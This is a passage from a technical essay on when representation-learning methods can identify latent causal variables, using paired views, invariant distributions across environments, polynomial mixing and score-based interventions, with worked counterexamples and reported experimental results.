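| The same, with dependence inside each group | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| The same, and the invariant block also influences the variant latents | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The 0.80 in the last row is consistent with the theorem, because the invariant block influences the variant latents there and even a perfect code for the block would predict them fairly well. The 0.37 is more of a problem, because the two groups are independent in that row and a code for the invariant block alone would score about zero. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that dependence inside the block makes it easier to compress. Three outputs were enough to predict the block almost perfectly, and the encoder used the other two partly for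 variant latents, which raises entropy. This wouldn't happen at the exact minimum of the loss, so training seems to have stopped short of it.

In the simulation's hardest setting, a linear regression from the code to the invariant block still reached an R² of 0.98. A code that wrapped around, giving distant values the same output, would usually score much lower, so the trained encoders probably avoided this problem with larger blocks.

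The second experiment used Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours. The second view came either from changing some latent variables and rendering the scene again, or from editing the pixels by cropping, distorting colours or rotating, as is usual in self-supervised learning.

When the views were new renderings, a classifier could identify the kind of object from the code with 100% accuracy, whichever latent variables had changed. When the views were made by editing pixels, accuracy depended on the edit. It was 42% with colour distortion alone, 14% with small crops alone, and 100% with both. Guessing among the seven kinds would also give about 14%, but the code learned from small crops alone predicted the background colour perfectly.

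None of these edits was meant to change the kind of object, so by the theorem the code should always have kept it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons why it sometimes didn't. Distorting colours creates pictures the renderer could never produce, which adds new variables that the encoder may pick up instead. Edits also tend to change several latent variables together, as in the exposure example. The kind of object is also discrete, while the theorem assumes continuous variables. By choosing an edit, a researcher in effect chooses the invariant block, which may not be the one they intended.

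### Views from different instruments

Unlike the two photographs, a photograph and a sound recording have different mixing functions. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) allowed the mixing function to differ between views in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*. They assumed that the latent variables are independent and that the second view depends on a noisy copy of each one. A classifier learns to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. Its score is a sum of terms, each containing one encoder output. Under these assumptions, the encoder recovers every latent variable separately, up to a reversible rescaling.

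This is finer than recovering a block, but it requires the two views to be "sufficiently distinct". For D latent variables, the condition uses a vector of length 2D, which contains the first and second derivatives of the log-density of each variable's noisy copy given its true value. There must always be 2D values of the noisy copies at which these vectors are linearly independent. Gaussian noise of constant size doesn't meet this condition when there are two or more variables, because all the second derivatives are constant.

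The rotation from the first section shows that such a failure can occur. Suppose shape and lamp are independent standard Gaussians, and each noisy copy is the true variable plus the same amount of Gaussian noise. Rotating the true variables and the noisy copies by the same angle leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged, so no method could rule out the rotation. If both views are noisy, the encoders recover only the noisy copies. Gresele and colleagues show that averaging can remove the noise when it is additive and the number of views grows without limit.

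Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also allow two mixing functions, but they return to exactly equal values and drop the assumption of independence. Each view may have latent variables of its own. For example, a photograph and its caption may both depend on an object's shape, while only the photograph depends on the lamp and only the caption depends on the choice of phrase. With a separate encoder for each view, agreement now means

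h1(shape, lamp) = h2(shape, phrase).

If the photograph stays fixed while the phrase varies, the left side doesn't change, so the right side can't either. This means h2 can't depend on the phrase. Likewise, h1 can't depend on the lamp, because the lamp can vary while the caption stays fixed. Both encoders therefore return the same function of shape.

In simulations with five settings, Daunhawer and colleagues found an R² of at least 0.95 for the invariant block and 0.00 for the variables that belonged to only one view. They then trained on rendered images with captions. The learned code captured the object's shape and position well once it had more than about four outputs, and it contained little information about variables that affected only the image. But it also predicted which of five types of phrase a caption used with 48–80% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing.

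Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to the phrase being discrete. The entropy term probably plays a part, because captions built from a short list of words produce only a limited number of codes, which cannot spread evenly over a continuous range. Encoding the phrase gives the encoder more distinct codes to spread out.

### More views give smaller blocks

With two views, a researcher can identify one block, which contains all the latent variables the views share. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extend this to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the latent variables. They prove that every set of two or more views block-identifies the latent variables common to all the views in the set.

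Suppose the object is a box, and the latent variables are its height, width and depth, and the lamp's strength. Three instruments record the box at the same moment. A photograph from the front depends on height, width and lamp strength. A photograph from the side depends on height, depth and lamp strength. A laser scan from the side uses its own light, so it depends only on height and depth.

| Views compared | Block identified |
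|---|---|
| Front photograph and side photograph | Height and lamp |
| Front photograph and scan | Height |
| Side photograph and scan | Height and depth |
| All three | Height |

In their multi-view paper, Yao and colleagues also give rules for combining blocks that are already identified. The intersection of two identified blocks is identifiable without further assumptions about dependence. Even if nobody had compared the front photograph with the scan, height could still be identified as the overlap between "height and lamp" and "height and depth".

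The complement rule covers what is left when one block is removed from another. For example, removing height from "height and lamp" leaves the lamp, which is identifiable if it is independent of height. As with variant latents in the previous section, the researcher must also train the output for the lamp to be independent of the output for height.

If the photographer uses a brighter lamp for taller boxes, the complement rule doesn't apply. A fourth view, from a light meter beside the box, could then help. The meter reading depends only on the lamp, so the front photograph and the meter together identify the lamp, however strongly its brightness depends on height. Width appears in only one view, so no comparison identifies it, and it can be recovered only if it is independent of height and lamp. A rule for unions would also join "height and lamp" and "height and depth" into one block of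 three variables if height, lamp and depth were all independent of one another.

The number of sets of two or more views grows quickly, from 4 with three views to 1,013 with ten. Training new encoders for each set would soon become impractical, so Yao and colleagues use one encoder per view and a selector for each set. This conflicts with the entropy term, which favours a code that spreads evenly over all possible outputs. Such a code has independent coordinates, so if height and lamp are dependent, it cannot represent them in separate coordinates. Yao and colleagues therefore pass the code through an additional function and maximise the entropy of that function's output. The code then has to keep its information, but its coordinates may stay dependent.

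Simulations tested the theory with four views and six latent variables. When the latent variables were independent, the codes predicted the shared ones with an R² close to 1 and the others with an R² close to 0. Tests on images compared the new method with Ada-GVAE, an earlier method that learns by reconstructing the pictures. On a disentanglement score that reaches 1 when each output follows a single latent variable, the new method scored 0.42 to Ada-GVAE's 0.11 on one dataset, and 0.30 to 0.09 on another. These are large improvements, but a score of 0.42 means the variables are still far from separate, even though the theory guarantees separation for both methods.

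Another experiment used two images and a caption of each scene, and a single training run reproduced the earlier results for pairs of images and for an image with its caption. In the main version of this test, the method received the correct positions of the shared variables in the code. Choosing those positions and the size of each block is a separate difficulty.

### Recent extensions

The theorem for several views assumes that all instruments record the same sample. Large collections often contain only pairs, such as images with captions and images with sound, but no captions with sound. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026) relaxes the assumption for this case. The pairs together must cover the whole shared block, but no single pair has to determine all of it. For example, if captions reveal an object's colour and sound recordings reveal its material, pairing images with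 each could recover both. Each kind of data must still preserve all the information about its own latent variables.

*Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) reduces the computation needed for training. Comparing every pair among ten kinds of data takes 45 comparisons, and this count grows roughly with the square of the number of kinds. The paper proves block-identifiability for a loss whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of kinds, and it allows each kind its own mixing function and private latent variables. The proof holds in the limit of unlimited data, while the experiments use a finite-sample approximation.

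*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) also identifies the block of latent variables that each subset of data types shares, but it restricts the causal graph. Shared variables may influence private ones but not the reverse, and the private variables of two data types may not influence each other. The 2023 theorem for several views allows any causal relations among the latent variables, so the newer result requires stronger assumptions about the causal graph.

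### Are matched views counterfactual?

Researchers often call pairs such as the two photographs "counterfactual" data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make this precise by describing the second view as what the picture would have looked like if the variant latents had been disturbed and everything else had stayed the same. In a structural causal model, this means keeping the original noise terms and changing only the equation that produces the variant latents.

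In their paper on the invariance principle, Yao and colleagues object to calling paired data "counterfactual", because a counterfactual outcome normally can't be observed, whereas both photographs exist. They also argue that the word makes the assumption of paired data sound strong, when it can be "much weaker than an intervention".

I think they are right about what has to happen to the latent variables. The photographer can nudge the lamp without knowing what usually determines its setting, and without cutting it off from its causes. Several variables may change at once, and the researcher needn't know which. In the box example, three instruments record one scene without anyone changing anything, and the blocks follow because the instruments respond to different variables.

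A literal counterfactual can be less useful than an ordinary pair of photographs. To compute one, Pearl's method keeps every noise term at its original value, including the camera's brightness setting u3. If only the lamp changes, exposure follows the lamp exactly and the sum z2 + z3 stays the same, which is the case where agreement failed to identify shape. The problem disappears if the photographer also changes the brightness setting between pictures. Von Kügelgen and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the disturbance adds enough new randomness to the variant latents.

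But paired data require someone to observe the same sample at least twice. This is easy with a box and a lamp. In the gene-editing experiments described earlier, it is usually impossible, because measuring the activity of a cell's genes normally destroys the cell. Biologists therefore have one collection of edited cells and another of unedited cells, with no way to match them.

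## Is it enough that two datasets share a distribution?

Edited and unedited cells do not come in pairs for which an encoder could be trained to produce matching outputs, but some latent variables may still have the same distribution in both datasets. If an edit does not affect a gene programme, the activity of that programme should have the same distribution in edited and unedited cells. Similarly, two studios that photograph different objects under different lamps may still photograph the same mix of shapes.

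A researcher can then train an encoder so that one of its outputs has the same distribution in both collections. A common penalty for this is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples. As the samples grow, the MMD shrinks to zero only if their distributions match.

Requiring the output to have the same distribution in both datasets is a much weaker test than requiring it to agree on each pair. When the photographs were paired, adding a tenth of the lamp's strength to the output caused a difference in almost every pair. But a change of lamp can raise the output for some photographs and lower it for others while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

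### One encoder for all environments

Suppose first that each studio has its own encoder, which the theorem of Yao and colleagues allows. Let F1(z2) be the share of photographs in the first studio with a weaker lamp than z2, and let F2(z2) be the same for the second studio. These are the cumulative distribution functions of lamp strength. The two encoders return

(F1(z2), z1) in the first studio and (F2(z2), z1) in the second.

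The first output is the percentile of the lamp's strength within its own studio, so it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both studios. Both encoders are invertible, but the output meant to recover shape encodes only the lamp. This construction works for any continuous distributions of lamp strength and any number of studios, so adding more studios doesn't help. Only the formal sufficiency constraint excludes it, and training can't enforce that constraint directly.

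A shared encoder usually prevents this. An encoder that returned F1(z2) in both studios would fail the test, because the distribution of F1(z2) is the same in both only if the lamp's distribution is too.

Even a single encoder can behave like two if the environments don't overlap. Suppose lamp strengths are uniform between 1 and 2 in the first studio and between 4 and 5 in the second. Every photograph then gives away its studio. An encoder can return

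(z2 − 1, arctan z1) for lamps below 3 and (z2 − 4, 10 + arctan z1) for lamps above 3.

The first output is uniform between 0 and 1 in both studios, but it again encodes only the lamp, although it was supposed to encode the shape. The second output gives both the shape and the studio, so the encoder loses no information. The encoder is also smooth wherever there are data.

### A curved blend

Now let the environments overlap and share one encoder. Shape and lamp are independent, and the researcher observes both directly. Shape follows N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, in both environments. The lamp follows N(0, 1) in the first and N(1, 1) in the second. Consider the encoder

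ẑ1 = z1 + (z2 − 0.5)², ẑ2 = z2.

The mapping is invertible, since ẑ2 gives the lamp and subtracting (ẑ2 − 0.5)² from ẑ1 gives the shape. The lamp's average is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, both half a unit from 0.5. The lamp's squared distance from 0.5 therefore has the same distribution in both environments, and so does ẑ1. This means ẑ1 passes the test even though it mixes shape with lamp.

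This example also shows that interventional discrepancy does not imply non-triviality. The slopes of the lamp's two log-densities are −z2 and 1 − z2, which differ by 1 at every value, so interventional discrepancy holds everywhere, but non-triviality still fails.

A third environment where the lamp averages 2 would expose this blend, because 2 is one and a half units from 0.5. Other blends would remain hidden. For example, cos(2πz2) doesn't change when z2 increases by a whole number, so z1 + cos(2πz2) has the same distribution whichever whole number the lamp averages. Adding more environments of this kind would never expose that blend.

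### Polynomial mixing leaves only affine maps

One way to exclude curved blends is to restrict the mixing function. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) do this for most of their results in *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*. They divide the latent variables into a "stable" set (the invariant block) and an "unstable" set (the variant latents). Their requirement on the invariant block can be as strong as an unchanged distribution or as weak as an unchanged range, mean or variance.

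The method trains an autoencoder whose encoder is shared by all environments. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that applies whenever the chosen property of the selected encoder outputs differs between environments.

The mixing function and the decoder, the part of the autoencoder that rebuilds the data x from the code ẑ, must both be polynomials of some finite degree p. The data can then be written as x = Gm, where m lists every product of latent variables up to degree p (1, z1, z2, z1², z1z2, z2² and so on) and G is a matrix of coefficients. G must have full column rank, which means that a linear calculation can recover all of m from x.

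Under these conditions, ẑ must be an affine function of z, so ẑ = Az + c with A an invertible matrix. The decoder expresses x as a polynomial of degree p in ẑ, so every product in the list is also a polynomial of degree at most p in ẑ. The list contains both z1 and z1 to the power p. If z1 were quadratic in ẑ, its pth power would have degree 2p, more than the p allowed. Each latent variable must therefore be affine in ẑ, and ẑ is then affine in the latent variables.

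This removes the curved blend. In that example the mixing function changed nothing, so it had degree 1, but a decoder needs degree 2 to undo the curved encoder. The remaining candidates all have the form a z1 + b z2 + c. Their mean is c in the first environment and b + c in the second, and these must match, so b must be zero. Matching the means of two environments is now enough. But the researcher has to know the degree. If the true degree is 1 and the decoder may use squares, the columns of G for the squares are all zero, so G no longer has full column rank and the curved blend is possible again.

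### A straight blend

Affine maps can fail as well. Let shape follow N(0, 1), and suppose the first photographer gives taller objects more light:

z2 = 0.5 z1 + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.75.

The lamp then has variance 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, and its covariance with shape is 0.5. In the second environment, the photographer ignores the object and draws the lamp from N(0, 2). This is a perfect intervention on the lamp. Now look at the sum z1 + z2. Its variance is

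1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 in the first environment and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

The sum follows N(0, 3) in both datasets, so the linear encoder (z1 + z2, z2) passes the test. The lamp's variance increased, but its correlation with shape disappeared, and these two changes cancel in the variance of the sum.

A blend a z1 + b z2 has variance a² + ab + b² in the first environment and a² + 2b² in the second. These are equal only if b = 0, which is the correct answer, or if a = b, which is the sum, so no other blends have this property. Suppose there is a third environment in which the lamp is again independent of shape but follows N(0, 3). The variance there is a² + 3b², which equals a² + 2b² only if b = 0. This rules out the sum, whose variance is 3 in the first two environments but 4 in the third.

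With only the first two environments, a researcher could also get the size of the block wrong. Ahuja and colleagues suggest first requiring every output to be invariant, then reducing the number of invariant outputs one at a time until training finds a solution. The invariance condition in their theorems applies to each output separately, and here z1 and z1 + z2 both satisfy it. The procedure would stop immediately, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that both latent variables are stable. Comparing the joint distribution of the outputs across environments would reveal the error, because the covariance of z1 and z1 + z2 is 1.5 in the first environment and 1 in the second. But it wouldn't show which output is the shape.

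### Changing only the noise

Suppose instead that the second photographer keeps the rule z2 = 0.5 z1 + noise and changes only the variance of the noise, v. Then

Var(a z1 + b z2) = (a + 0.5b)² + b² v,

which depends on v unless b = 0. A single new environment now excludes every blend. This is an imperfect intervention, usually considered less informative than a perfect one, yet it succeeds where the perfect one failed. The lamp's dependence on shape stays the same, so it can't cancel the change in the noise.

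Theorem 2 of Ahuja and colleagues generalises this calculation. It assumes that each latent variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and that no variant latent causes any latent in the invariant block. It also assumes that each new environment changes the noise of exactly one variant latent, and that every variant latent's noise changes in at least one environment. If the mixing is also polynomial, the selected outputs recover the invariant block up to an affine map.

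The proof works backwards along the causal chain, which here runs from shape to lamp to exposure. In the environment where the noise of exposure changed, an output a z1 + b z2 + c z3 is the sum of c times that noise and an independent remainder whose distribution is the same as before. If the output's distribution is also the same as before, then so is the distribution of c times the noise, which means c = 0. Exposure then drops out of the output, and the same argument in the environment where the lamp's noise changed gives b = 0. Three environments are enough for this chain. In general, the theorem requires the original environment and one more for each variant latent. It still holds when the latent variables have hidden common causes, provided each noise term is independent of those causes.

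Theorem 3 allows two variant latents to change at once, and then their effects can cancel. If one noise gains variance and the other loses it, some blend of the two keeps the same total. Ahuja and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with randomly drawn variances and at least two variables that cause no other latent variable. They then wait for environments in which both variances rise or both fall. With d latent variables, the result holds with probability 1 − δ if each variant latent has more than

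log(d/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/(2d)))

turns. For ten variables and 95% certainty, this is 104 turns each, or about 1,040 environments in all.

That number is only a rough guide. The calculation treats the environments as independent trials, but it compares them all with the same original variances. If one original variance was unusually high and another unusually low, the two will rarely move in the same direction. The theorem's condition is also stronger than necessary, because movements in opposite directions are informative too. A blend that cancels one pair of random changes will almost never cancel a second pair, so two environments that change the same two variables should normally exclude both variables.

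### Sharing only a range

Theorems 2 and 3 assume one causal graph for all the data. Real datasets may not have one, since a cat may chase a dog in one picture and the dog may chase the cat in another. Theorem 4 drops the graph and also weakens the invariance condition, requiring only that each variable in the invariant block have the same smallest and largest value in every environment.

Suppose shape (z1) ranges from 0 to 1 in both environments, while the lamp (z2) ranges from 0 to 1 in the first and from 0 to 2 in the second, and every combination of values occurs. If b is positive, the largest value of z1 + b z2 is 1 + b in the first environment and 1 + 2b in the second. If b is negative, the smallest value is b in the first and 2b in the second. In both cases the range differs between environments, which shows that the lamp is mixed in with shape.

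With two lamps, the changes can cancel again. If one lamp's range grows from 0–1 to 0–2 while the other's shrinks from 0–2 to 0–1, their sum runs from 0 to 3 in both environments. Theorem 4 therefore requires a pair of environments in which, for any setting in the first, the second contains a setting where every variant latent is larger and no other variable is smaller. This pair covers outputs whose coefficients are all positive. Other combinations of signs need their own pairs. Since d coefficients have 2^d sign combinations, Ahuja and colleagues put the total at about 2^(d+1) environments, or 2,048 for ten variables.

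Far fewer environments can be enough if the possible settings in each form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, because the extremes of an affine output then always lie at corners. Ahuja and colleagues show that d + 1 environments are then sufficient, as long as the corners differ enough between environments. They drew random polytopes for two latent variables 10,000 times, and the main condition held every time. In the simplest case, where all combinations of values are possible, two environments are enough if every variant latent has a wider range in the first than in the second. The width of an output's range is then the sum of the widths of the variables' ranges, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. This sum can be the same in both environments only if the coefficients of all the variant latents are zero.

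The theorem is useless for Gaussian variables, whose range is infinite in every environment whatever their variance.

### Without the polynomial

Theorem 5 keeps the invariant range but allows any smooth, reversible mixing. It covers two latent variables, both between 0 and 1, with the range of z2 drawn at random for each environment. An appendix extends it to more variables. The conclusion is much weaker than before, because the theorem only excludes a family of functions rather than showing that the selected output depends on z1 alone. These are functions whose lowest value rises by a set amount when z2 is confined to some interval. Given enough environments, one will probably include the lowest point and another will miss it, so the output's range will differ between them.

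The number of environments grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the family. Even for the one-parameter family that Ahuja and colleagues use as an illustration, (z1 − ½)² + (z2 − θ)², their formula gives roughly 400 million environments with their constants, a margin of 0.1 at the edges and 95% certainty. This is a worst-case bound, and choosing the constants more carefully would reduce it a good deal.

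More environments can't close the remaining gap. Take the output

ẑ1 = z1 + 0.5 z2 z1 (1 − z1).

The blend equals 0 when z1 = 0 and 1 when z1 = 1, and in between it rises with z1 for every value of the lamp. Its range is 0 to 1 in every environment where shape can take all its values. Together with z2 it forms an invertible encoder, but it depends on the lamp. When mixing is unrestricted, requiring an invariant range can never exclude this blend.

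| Theorem | What stays the same | What changes | Mixing | Environments for d latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distribution of each invariant variable | Noise of one variant latent at a time | Polynomial | One, plus one for each variant latent |
| 3 | Distribution of each invariant variable | Gaussian noise of two variant latents at a time | Polynomial | About 1,040 for d = 10 and 95% certainty |
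| 4 | Smallest and largest values | Ranges of the variant latents | Polynomial | About 2^(d+1), or d + 1 for suitable polytopes |
| 5 | Smallest and largest values | Ranges of the variant latents, drawn at random | Any smooth, reversible function | Exponential in the number of parameters; excludes only some blends |

### What non-triviality demands of environments

Yao and colleagues treat the work of Ahuja and colleagues as a special case of their theorem. They say that an invariant distribution, range, mean or variance is enough to block-identify the invariant latents, and that assuming polynomial mixing only narrows the remaining ambiguity from smooth to affine. Without that assumption, they write, "we can also consider a general nonparametric setting".

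The examples above show that polynomial mixing does more than this. It removes the curved functions that would otherwise violate non-triviality. Without it, an invariant range fails because of the blend just described. An invariant mean fails too, for any finite number of environments. With K environments, choose a polynomial q(z2) with K coefficients and no constant term. Requiring its mean to be equal in all K environments gives K − 1 linear equations. There are more unknowns than equations, so some nonzero q satisfies them all, and z1 + q(z2) has the same mean everywhere. (This needs only that the lamp's moments are finite.)

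An invariant distribution is a stronger requirement, and it can suffice when the environments are varied enough. Suppose that shape and lamp are independent and that the lamp follows N(m, 1), with an environment for every m in some interval. If an output has the same distribution in all of these environments, it must also have the same distribution at every lamp strength. This follows from the completeness of this family of Gaussians, which means that a function of the lamp whose average is the same for every such m must be constant. The blend with the cosine is ruled out because it has the same distribution only in environments whose values of m differ by whole numbers. If the output also rises with shape at every lamp strength, it depends on shape alone, by the same percentile-matching argument that identified a single variant latent.

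For unmatched environments, whether non-triviality holds depends on both the mixing function and the collection of environments. The more restricted the mixing function is, the less the environments have to vary. A few well-chosen changes may exclude every blend when the ambiguity is affine, but unrestricted mixing requires something close to a continuum of different distributions, or a separate proof that the available ones are enough.

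### How the method performed

Ahuja and colleagues tested the autoencoder on simulated data in which half the latent variables were stable. The stable ones were always uniform between 0 and 1. Each unstable one was uniform over a range with both ends between −5 and 5, and the simulation drew a new range for each environment. The penalty combined MMD with differences in the smallest and largest values. Because a single extreme value is noisy, they compared the ten most extreme values in each batch.

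The table shows results for linear mixing and independent latent variables. The first number in each cell is the R² for predicting the invariant block from the selected outputs with a linear regression, which should be near 1. The second is the R² for predicting the variant latents, which should be near 0.

| Latent variables | 2 environments | 4 environments | 8 environments | 16 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
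| 8 | 0.63, 0.19 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.99, 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.53, 0.24 | 0.82, 0.10 | 0.93, 0.06 | 0.97, 0.04 |
| 32 | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.64, 0.17 | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.91, 0.08 |
| 64 | 0.33, 0.44 | 0.39, 0.30 | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.80, 0.12 |

A rough count of equations explains the pattern. Each extra environment adds two equations for an output, one for its smallest value and one for its largest. The unknowns are the coefficients of the variant latents. With 4 variant latents, 3 environments give enough equations, and the result is almost perfect with 4 or more environments. With 32 variant latents, 17 environments would be needed, but the experiment stopped at 16. The number of environments needed in practice seems to grow in proportion to the number of variant latents, far more slowly than the worst case in Theorem 4. But these environments were unusually favourable, because the range of every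 variant latent changed independently in each one.

The method also worked with cubic mixing of 14 latent variables. After training for reconstruction alone, the selected outputs predicted the invariant block with an R² of 0.27 and the variant latents with 0.71. Adding the invariance penalty, with 16 environments, raised the first figure to 0.95 and lowered the second to 0.01. The theory doesn't strictly cover this case, because a cubic in 14 variables has 680 terms, so G can have full column rank only with at least 680 measurements, and the simulation had 200. The rank condition may therefore be stronger than the method needs.

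Images were harder. In one dataset showing two balls, one ball stayed within the same rectangle in every environment, while the other's rectangle moved between environments. With 16 environments and independent positions, the selected outputs predicted the first ball's position with an R² of 0.81 and the second's with 0.18. MMD alone gave R² values of 0.63 and 0.27.

Another dataset contained handwritten digits whose colours varied between environments. A classifier could identify the digit from the selected outputs 74% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, but these outputs still predicted colour with an R² of 0.28. Using MMD alone left the accuracy almost unchanged at 73% but raised the R² for colour to 0.63. Increasing the number of environments from 2 to 16 barely changed the digit accuracy and lowered the R² for colour from 0.73 to 0.28. In this test, extra environments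 mainly helped to remove the variant latents from the code.

### Different instruments and different samples

So far every environment has had the same mixing function, which allows a single encoder. Biological datasets often don't share a mixing function. For example, biologists may photograph some cells under a microscope and sequence the genes of others. Each kind of data then needs its own encoder, and the percentile trick can be used again.

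*Unpaired Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning* (Sturma, Drton and colleagues, 2023) avoids the trick by assuming that everything is linear. Each instrument records a linear mixture of latent variables, some shared by all the instruments and some specific to that one. Each latent variable is a linear function of its causes plus an independent noise term. The noise terms must be non-Gaussian and asymmetric, and no two may have the same distribution.

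The method first runs independent component analysis on each instrument's data separately, which recovers that instrument's noise terms up to order, sign and scale. It then compares the noise terms across instruments. It treats two terms with the same distribution as the same latent noise, and any term without a match as specific to one instrument.

Linearity rules out the percentile trick, which bends the lamp's scale until its distribution fits. A linear method can only stretch or flip the scale. Fixing every variance at 1 prevents stretching, and an asymmetric distribution rules out flipping because it doesn't match its mirror image. Sturma and colleagues prove that two instruments are enough to recover the number of shared variables and the joint distribution of all the measurements, even though nobody observed them all together. A biologist could then predict what a sequenced cell would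 have looked like under the microscope.

At this stage the method recovers only the independent noise terms. Finding the causal variables and their graph takes further assumptions about which measurements depend on which variables. The matching also relies entirely on different noise terms having different distributions. If two shared noise terms have the same distribution, the method can swap them in one instrument without any visible effect. If each instrument has a private noise term and the two have the same distribution, the method will treat them as one shared variable. Sturma and colleagues point out that distributions chosen at random would differ with probability one. But the distributions of measurement noise aren't chosen at random, and quite different instruments may well produce noise of similar shape.

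With finite data, the method uses a standard statistical test to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. In simulations with few samples, adding a third instrument reduced the number of shared variables the method found but made false matches much rarer. Sturma and colleagues prove that the probability of a false match shrinks exponentially with the number of instruments.

More recent work relaxes several of these assumptions. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a tutorial on methods for shared information, describes how Timilsina and colleagues recover the shared part of linear mixtures by directly minimising the difference between distributions from two kinds of data. It also describes Shrestha and Fu's method for unmatched environments that share a block of latent variables but each have their own style. This method doesn't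 require knowing the size of either part, provided training favours sparse representations.

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses block recovery to predict labels in a new environment. It separates the latent variables related to the label into groups, such as its causes and its effects, and shows that recovering each group up to an invertible map is enough. The method assumes that changes in distribution between environments involve only a few dimensions.

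Two other papers return to linear mixing and cover how the environments have to differ. In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026), the latent variables may depend on one another, and each environment rescales them by its own factors. If the rescaling is diverse enough, the data determine the latent variables up to order, scale and sign. The sign can flip from one environment to the next without affecting the data, so a researcher may learn how far a variable is from zero in each environment but not in which direction.

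The environments must affect the variables differently, because if each environment doubled or halved all the variables together, every blend of them would double or halve too. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) gives a simple condition for Gaussian latent variables: two environments are enough if the ratio between a variable's variances in the two environments is different for every variable. In the first example with two lamps, this ratio was 1 for shape and 4 for the lamp, so the condition held. The condition is still sufficient if the two datasets are mixed together and the labels showing which environment each sample came from are lost.

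## Are interventions needed, or only what they leave unchanged?

In the examples with two studios, the researcher knew that both photographed the same mix of shapes. An intervention gives a reason to expect this kind of invariance. If an experimenter changes how one variable arises and leaves every other mechanism alone, the causal graph determines what stays the same. Yao and colleagues argue that recovering the variables requires only the invariance, whether or not it comes from an intervention. But interventions preserve both marginal distributions and scores, and the argument has to be checked separately for each.

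### What a change of lamp preserves

Earlier, we saw that when a new photographer sets the lamp by a different rule, shape keeps its distribution and exposure keeps its score. To derive this for shape, replace the middle factor of the density p(z1) p(z2 | z1) p(z3 | z2) with p̃(z2 | z1), then integrate over exposure and the lamp:

∫∫ p(z1) p̃(z2 | z1) p(z3 | z2) dz3 dz2 = p(z1).

Both conditional densities integrate to 1, whatever the new photographer does. The same calculation works in any causal graph without loops, so an intervention preserves the joint distribution of all variables other than its target and the target's direct or indirect effects.

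For the score, subtract the old log-density from the new one. The terms for shape and exposure cancel, which leaves

r2 = log p̃(z2 | z1) − log p(z2 | z1).

The change in the score is the slope of r2 in each direction. The slope is zero for exposure because r2 doesn't contain z3. For example, suppose the lamp used to equal shape plus standard Gaussian noise, and the new photographer draws it from N(0, 1). Then r2 = z1²/2 − z1z2, and its slopes in the three directions are z1 − z2, −z1 and 0.

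In general, an intervention can change the score only in the directions of its target and the target's direct causes. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) also proves that a perfect intervention always changes the score in all of those directions, and that an imperfect one does too if each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

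### How score-based methods work

The log-ratio r2 can be computed from the photographs alone. The same mixing function produces both collections, so going from latent variables to pixels multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Varici and colleagues estimate the slopes of the log-ratio once, for the observed data, and then multiply them by the decoder's matrix of derivatives to get the slopes for any candidate encoder.

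With one intervention per variable, these slopes form a table with a row for each dataset and a column for each encoder output. The method looks for an encoder that makes as many entries as possible zero. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea for linear mixing in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*. They showed that the correct transformation makes the score vary least between datasets.

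Mixing adds nonzero entries. For example, suppose an encoder returns (z1, z2 + z1, z3). Raising its first output while holding the others fixed means raising shape and lowering the lamp by the same amount. This changes the log-ratio r3 in the dataset with a new camera, because r3 depends on lamp and exposure. The corresponding entry for the correct encoder is zero because shape is not a direct cause of exposure.

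Some mixing adds no nonzero entries. With the encoder (z1, z2, z3 + z2), raising the second output alone means raising the lamp and lowering exposure. This changes r3, but its entry for the lamp was already nonzero because the lamp directly causes exposure. A perfect intervention on exposure reveals the error, because it makes exposure independent of the lamp while z3 + z2 still depends on it. For linear mixing, the algorithm therefore ends by enforcing independence when the interventions are perfect.

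The table gives the main results of Varici and colleagues. Each theorem also uses one dataset without an intervention.

| Mixing | Interventions on each variable | What the method recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One perfect | Each variable, up to order and scale |
| Linear | One imperfect | Each variable, up to linear mixing with its direct and indirect causes |
| Linear, with sufficiently nonlinear causal mechanisms | One imperfect | Each variable, up to linear mixing with some of its direct causes |
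| Any smooth, reversible function | Two perfect | Each variable, up to order and a reversible rescaling |

In the third row, a variable's direct cause stays mixed into it only if that cause also directly causes everything the variable directly causes. In the chain, this affects only exposure, which may still contain some of the lamp.

Nonlinear mechanisms help because a blend can go undetected when mechanisms are linear. Suppose exposure is z3 = u3 − z2, as before, and the new camera changes only the distribution of u3. Then r3 depends on lamp and exposure only through their sum. With the encoder (z1, z2 + z1, z3 − z1), raising the first output with the other two fixed lowers the lamp and raises exposure by the same amount, so the sum and r3 don't change. This blended encoder therefore has as many zeros as the correct one.

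### Two perfect interventions on the same variable

When the mixing can be any smooth function, a second perfect intervention on each variable makes the problem much simpler. Suppose one collection draws the lamp at random from p̃(z2) and another draws it from p̂(z2). The log-ratio between the two collections is

log p̃(z2) − log p̂(z2),

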